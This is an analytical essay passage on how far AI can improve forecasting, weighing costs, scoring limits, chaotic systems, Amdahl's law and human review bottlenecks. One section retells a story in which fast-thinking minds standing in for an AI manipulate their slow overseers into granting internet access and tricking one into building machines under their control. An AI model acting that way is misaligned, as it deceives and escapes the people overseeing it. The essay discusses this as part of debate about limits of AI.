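The gains in price and quantity are much clearer. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At the $8 that Alexander paid, a thousand forecasts cost $8,000 instead of $10 million. He points out that people who are curious about a news story wouldn't hire a team of superforecasters, but might well spend $8.

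Keeping forecasts up to date is more expensive than making them once. Suppose a government wants to revise 10,000 forecasts every hour, and each revision takes an AI five minutes and costs $8. The government would need 834 copies of the AI running at all times and would spend $80,000 an hour, or about $1.9 million a day. It would do better to have a cheap program monitor the news and to revise only the forecasts that a story affects. If stories affected 1 percent of the forecasts each hour, nine copies could do the work for $800 an hour. If people made the same 100 revisions and each took an hour, the government would need 100 forecasters working at all times, or about 420 employees.

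Revising quickly can improve a forecaster's score more than a small advantage in accuracy. For example, two forecasters might agree throughout a 30-day question except after news on the tenth day that should raise the probability from 50 to 90 percent. One revises immediately and the other takes three days. If the event happens, the quick forecaster leads by 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 59 points, on each of those three days. That lead averages 5.9 points over the 30 days, several times the Pros' lead in spring 2026, even though neither forecaster understood the news better.

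Low prices also let forecasters ask about combinations of events. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander discusses how to estimate what a change of government would do to the economy. Voters may choose one party because the economy is already doing badly, so comparing forecasts for the two parties isn't enough. A forecaster can try to separate the effect of the change from other causes by forecasting the economy under many combinations of circumstances, such as war or high prices. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. At $8 per AI forecast, covering them all would cost about $8,200, while human superforecasters might charge over $10 million.

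However, a thousand forecasts may not be worth even $8,200 if they are poor. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, will that happen?" than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Alexander also says that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year, so a thousand forecasts about AI would probably share that bias.

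Companies that sell AI forecasts often cite trading profits. A founder of Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, which the Hindustan Times calls the sixth-best return in the site's history. FutureSearch had gained 6 percent on a $100,000 portfolio since June. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25 percent. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder says AI systems will soon dominate prediction markets. All of these people have a product to sell, and founders whose bots lost money have little reason to report it.

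Even if every figure is right, the profits may come more from finding many bets quickly than from forecasting accurately. About 550 successive gains of 2 percent would turn $35 into $1.9 million. A system that finds 18 such bets a week could do this in seven months, but a person who needs several days to find each one would take more than five years. Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten, saying that AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The Preseen founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat because his system had already made the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest. This suggests that the system found badly priced bets before anyone else did, but it doesn't show that a careful team would have given worse probabilities for the same events.

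### How much room is left?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting depends on whether trained teams are already close to the irreducible error.

The Brier score shows why this is hard to settle. Let *p* be the best probability anyone could give for an event on the available evidence, and let *q* be the probability that a forecaster actually gives. Her expected score, where lower is better, is

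*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is irreducible error, and only the second part measures the forecaster's mistake. If *p* is 70 percent and she says 60 percent, her expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Correcting her ten-point error would improve that score by less than 5 percent, so a small improvement may be most of what is possible. But nobody can observe *p*, so a forecaster who scores 0.22 can't tell how much of it comes from her own mistake.

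Daniel Reeves thinks the limit is close, based on a study of sports results and film revenues that he and colleagues published in 2010. In it, prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for films. The sports model used only which team was at home and how often each had won. If thousands of people betting their own money can barely improve on that, the remaining error may be due to chance.

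Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that 3 percent is more than it sounds. The market's improvement on the simple model was half as large as the improvement from knowing how good the two teams were. He also thinks sport is a misleading example, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won.

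Reeves and his colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at American football games between a team that usually won and one that usually lost. The typical error was 15.1 points for a model that knew only which team was at home, 13.5 for a model that also knew the teams' records, and 13.0 for the best market. So even in these games, switching to the market reduced the error by less than a third as much as adding the records did.

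Alexander remains unconvinced, because world events seem to be much easier to predict than sport. A forecaster who always says 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25. The sports markets improved on this by 0.04, and the Pros on Metaculus by 0.13. An improvement of 0.04 means a forecaster can justifiably say 70 percent on a typical question, while 0.13 means they can say 86 percent. This is a good reason not to apply the limit for football to politics. But it doesn't show that anyone could do better than the Pros, who may already be predicting as well as possible.

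Alexander is a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but says there is no reason the limit should be at the human level. It suggests that people would have wrongly placed the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without special tools in 2020.

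This history is a good reason to be wary of claims that today's best is the best possible. But forecasters would also keep setting records as they approached a limit, only with smaller and smaller improvements. The reply doesn't measure whether the improvements have been shrinking, and it concedes that there may not be much room left to improve.

Alexander tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. He uses a scale on which an average person scores about 0, the Pros about 35, and a perfect forecaster 100. Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters, scores up to 50. He then makes three guesses about the highest score AI could reach, each based on a different past improvement. To illustrate these scores, he imagines a prediction market that puts the probability of an event at 50 percent when the event will happen, and estimates the average probability an AI system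 with each score would give.

His answers are 54, 56 and 62 percent, which sound modest. But suppose the market says 50 percent on many questions, and a better forecaster says 50 percent plus *d* on half of them and 50 percent minus *d* on the others. If her probabilities are right, her average for the events that do happen is 0.5 + 2*d*². An average of 54 percent then makes *d* about 14 percentage points, so she can tell events with a 64 percent chance from events with a 36 percent chance when the market can't tell them apart at all. The last column of the table gives the lead she could expect over the market, on the same scale as the bots' scores against the Pros:

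| Past improvement that Alexander uses | Highest AI score | Average for events that happen | Her separate forecasts | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% | 4 points |
| From professional superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% | 6 points |
| From the best human chess to the best machine chess | 85 | 62% | 74% and 26% | 13 points |

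Alexander calls some of this napkin maths and admits he had AI help with it. The two larger estimates depend heavily on Samotsvety's score of 50. He takes that score from the team's own account of its record and describes it as "something of an advertisement". A reviewer told him that 40 would be more realistic. At 40, Samotsvety would be 5 points ahead of the Pros instead of 15, the second estimate would fall from 65 to 45, and the chess estimate would be no higher than 55. He still thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters.

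In spring 2026 the uncertainty in the bots' score was about 3.6 points either way, so a lead of 13 points would be obvious after one season, but a lead of 4 might not be. Most real questions aren't evenly balanced, which would make the leads smaller, so several seasons might be needed. If AI models keep improving at other tasks for two years and the best bots stay within a point or two of the Pros, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably have been right. If the bots' lead passes 6 points and keeps growing, they will have been wrong. If the lead holds steady at 3 points, the two sides will still disagree about what counts as "meaningfully". In July 2026 Alexander expected a good indication within a year and a decisive answer within two.

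The test would also have to compare forecasts of geopolitical events. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about those, so a lead that came from share prices wouldn't count against them. Both sides would have to submit their forecasts at the same moment, or quick revision could be mistaken for better judgement. The human team would have to work without AI forecasters, although some people no longer do. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, already treats his firm's system as another professional whose opinion he can consult.

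Forecasters with equal scores on short-range questions might also differ at longer range. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If an AI system could extend the superforecasters' range by a similar factor, that would show that even the sort of forecasting they do best could be improved. The Cup's questions cover only about four months, so they can't test this. A test of 300-day forecasts would take at least 300 days, even if the system made every forecast in five minutes.

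## What can faster thinking not speed up?

The 300-day wait to score a forecast is an outside bottleneck, a step whose length doesn't depend on how fast anyone thinks. Experiments, deliveries and official decisions can be outside bottlenecks too.

Suppose a team needs 100 days to find a paint that keeps barnacles off ships. It spends 40 days reading, designing paints and analysing results, and 60 days waiting while painted panels hang in a harbour. If the team thought ten times as fast, the project would take 64 days. Even if it thought infinitely fast, the project would take 60 days, so it would be only 1.67 times as fast as before.

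In general, if thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the project can never become more than 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast:

| Share of time spent on outside bottlenecks | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast thinking |
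|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the shipowner needs the paint in 70 days, a team that thinks four times as fast will just manage it. No thinking speed is enough to meet a 50-day deadline, because the longest chain of steps includes the panels' time in the harbour, which faster thinking can't shorten.

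The formula assumes that the team never thinks while it waits. If it does 20 days of its thinking while the panels are in the water, the original project takes only 80 days, and infinitely fast thinking makes it only 1.33 times as fast. Some projects involve hardly any thinking that could be sped up. Scientists can design a messenger-RNA vaccine in two days, but testing, manufacturing and approving it may take a year or more. Instant design would shorten such a project by about half a percent.

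### Can better thinking remove the slow steps?

Amdahl's law applies to a project whose plan stays the same, but a good thinker may change the plan. Suppose the 60 days in the harbour are five rounds of 12 days, because each round's results suggest which paints to try next. A team that thinks a hundred times as fast could do ten times as much thinking as before in four days. If the extra thinking helped it choose paints well enough to need only two rounds, the project would take 28 days and meet the 50-day deadline. But the project would still take at least 12 days if the shipowner insists on seeing the paint survive one round in the sea.

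Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives a historical example of thinking that made some experiments unnecessary. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. Anyone who trusted his equation could skip testing gunpowder rockets for that purpose. But no rocket reached space for another 41 years, presumably in part because engineers still had to build and test liquid-fuel rockets.

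Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked a prediction that came true. It mainly complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI may become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It suggests choosing one technology, such as molecular nanotechnology, and estimating how much sooner AI workers could develop it if they worked a hundred times as fast as people. It knows of only one public analysis of this kind, on solar power built by robots. So for most technologies, nobody has estimated how many of the slow steps better thinking could remove.

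### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Some predictions fail because nobody can measure the present precisely enough. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) shows this with a simplified, frictionless pinball table that has three round discs. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

Two balls on parallel paths a hair's breadth apart hit the curved edge of a disc at slightly different points and leave at slightly different angles, so they are further apart when they reach the next disc. If each disc has radius *R* and the discs are at least a distance *L* apart, the gap grows by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R* at every bounce. Heninger takes *R* as 2 centimetres and *L* as 5 centimetres, which gives a factor of at least 5.

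Let *e* be the error in the ball's measured starting position and *a* the largest error that still leaves a prediction useful. The number of bounces that anyone can predict is then at most

ln(*a*/*e*)/ln 5.

If *e* is a tenth of a millimetre and *a* is 2 centimetres, that is about three bounces. A measurement a million times as precise adds ln(1,000,000)/ln 5, or about 8.6 bounces, for a total of about 12. This is Heninger's limit for a starting error the size of an atom.

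A computer that simulates the ball a million times faster gets the same path sooner, with the same error. Faster thinking might help someone design a better camera, as Heninger allows, but somebody would still have to build it. His limit of 12 bounces is less firm than he suggests, because he treats the width of an atom as the finest possible precision, and gravitational-wave detectors already measure mirror movements much smaller than that. But even a hundred-millionfold improvement in precision would add only about 11 bounces.

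Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the argument to other chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. As in a search where each new choice doubles the work, an enormous gain adds only a few more steps. They give the example of detailed weather simulations, which after about ten days predict less accurately than past records for the same place do.

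The limit on weather forecasts may be stricter than logarithmic. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, writes that there seems to be a fixed time beyond which nobody can predict the motion of a fluid, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds four days to a forecast, the next two, the next one, and so on. No number of improvements would then add more than eight days. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe weather simulations in which tiny errors grow in storm clouds and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

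Forecasters can still predict averages much further ahead. They can expect January in London to be colder than July without knowing whether it will rain there on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could predict averages better than people can, though in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

### Steering instead of predicting

People can sometimes get what they want from a system without predicting it. Heninger himself points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that an AI system could beat people at pinball by doing this better or reacting faster.

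Critics of Heninger's argument add that good players can keep scoring for a very long time, so a limit on predicting a ball that nobody touches hardly limits skill. They are right about pinball, because a player can correct errors while they are still small. Suppose a device measures the ball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre and can nudge it after every bounce. The error grows only to half a millimetre before each correction, so the ball can follow a chosen path indefinitely. A slower device that acts only after every fourth bounce lets the error grow to 6 centimetres, and the ball may miss the disc altogether.

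According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), controlling a chaotic system requires corrections that come faster than its Lyapunov time, roughly the time an error takes to grow by a fixed factor. Speed may therefore be what someone needs to steer the ball, though it doesn't help someone who only watches it.

Steering also requires a way to act on the system. To control the weather, by seeding clouds for example, people would have to adjust their interventions every day. AI Impacts doubts that anyone could completely control a human brain, because the corrections would have to reach precise places inside it more than once a second. A shipping company that can neither predict the weather far ahead nor control it may instead choose its route a few days at a time.

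### What if the evidence is missing?

Before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about the danger of the flights. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026) recalls that CIA analysts, without photographs, wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, since it had never done anything like that before. Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, thinks a system trained only on the past would tend to make the same mistake.

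A thousand more analysts rereading the existing reports could not have produced a photograph that nobody had taken. Better analysts might have been less certain and pressed for a flight to take one. But the officials would still have had to agree to the flight, and faster analysis doesn't settle a political disagreement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks people greatly underestimate how much a fast and clever thinker could learn from very little evidence. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), everyone on Earth is much cleverer than we are, and the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit (a single yes or no) per second. After about four million bits, the flickering stops for ten years. Scientists gradually work out that the pattern is a picture from a universe with different physics, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

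These aliens turn out to be slow and not very bright. The humans study their psychology, talk them into providing internet access, and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that become tiny machines under human control. This takes half a billion years for the humans but three days for the aliens, so the humans live about 60 billion times as fast. The humans represent an AI system and the aliens represent us.

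Yudkowsky wrote the story partly to answer people who say there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a given amount of data. He agrees that the limit exists. On average, a bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 bits could be enough to pick out one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones, and a few seconds of video contain far more than 20 bits. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple.

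Critics object that the people in the story already have their own world's physics and thousands of years of science to draw on. A mind that had seen only the apple would have much less to compare it with. This is a fair objection to the webcam example, but it matters less for a system that has read much of what people have written.

Yudkowsky himself states a condition that is harder to get around: nothing can be learned from a bit about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A falling apple looks almost exactly the same under Newton's theory as under Einstein's. The superintelligence could include both theories in its list, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it would need other evidence to find out which was right.

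The scientists in the story have the same problem. After years of thought, they have two leading theories. When the stars flicker again, the first 128 bits, or about two minutes of signal, discredit one of them. The next picture, ten years later, forces a major change to the other. More thinking gives the scientists better theories, but they still have to wait for new data to test them.

### Learning at the world's own pace

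Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the same is true of most practical skills. Nobody gets good at solving problems without a source of those problems, Reed says, and the only source is slow contact with the real world. An AI company may have plenty of text about drones but little data showing which of several designs would help Ukraine most. Learning a thousand times more from each example doesn't help if the relevant examples don't exist.

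He doesn't think simulation can supply the missing data either, because the outcome depends on what customers or opponents will do, and a simulator doesn't have that information in advance. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He plans his strategy for weeks, and the other players wreck it within minutes.

Reed calls part of his argument a guess, and he exempts programming, where the text is the work itself. He is arguing against the idea that AI systems could become superhuman at almost everything inside an isolated data centre, but systems that already work for thousands of companies can get some of the experience he thinks they need. His argument is most convincing for jobs such as selling a new product, where even the buyers may not know what they want until they see it.

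Research on human experts supports him up to a point. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* explains that practice improves a skill only when people find out how well they did. Weather forecasters, who soon learn whether they were right, become good at their jobs, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts often don't. But Sotala argues that the existence of limits to prediction doesn't show that people are already close to them, and concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

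Extra copies can help with slow feedback in a way that speed can't. Suppose an adviser learns whether a decision was right only after a year. If she makes one decision at a time, she can learn from ten decisions in ten years, and thinking a million times as fast wouldn't raise that number. But a thousand copies that each advise a different client could learn from a thousand decisions in the first year, if they shared the results. They still wouldn't know what happens to the clients in the second year.

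### How fast can people check the results?

Somebody may have to check a finished analysis before anyone can use it. Software provides the best evidence of how much this matters. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that the newest AI tools, together with earlier ones, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 percent, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases by only 30 percent.

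Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages that people still do, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with a single stage, where code *c* and human effort *h* have equal weight, this makes output

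(½*c*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*h*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If code (*c*) and human effort (*h*) both start at 1 and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent. As in Amdahl's law, the part that stays the same, here human effort, soon limits the result.

A count of releases can miss some of the benefit, because one release may contain more improvements than another. Demirer and colleagues could also judge quality only indirectly. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

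A company that can't check work fast enough can also check it less carefully. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that the engineers came close to this in the tenth month. Each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

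The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of the changes later, which is mildly reassuring. But this counts only the problems somebody noticed, and some faults take years to appear. Developers chose when to start using AI, so He and colleagues can't say exactly how much of the extra output AI caused.

The pattern is similar in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that another person reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. But for "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many AI agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by another person fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

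Mathematicians have a similar backlog. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an AI model. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one, checking them all would take about 29,000 hours, or 18 years of one person's work. Many include proofs in Lean, so people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

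Nobody can write a Lean proof that a contract is corrupt or that a witness is lying. But people can sometimes redesign the check, as the paint team redesigned its experiment. If an editor has 1,000 findings from an AI system and time to check only 50, she can pick those 50 at random. If all 50 are right, she can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 6 percent of the findings, or 60, are wrong. Like the tax office's random sample, this is enough to estimate how common corruption is but not to name the people involved. Any unchecked finding could still be false, so she has to check each one before she publishes it.
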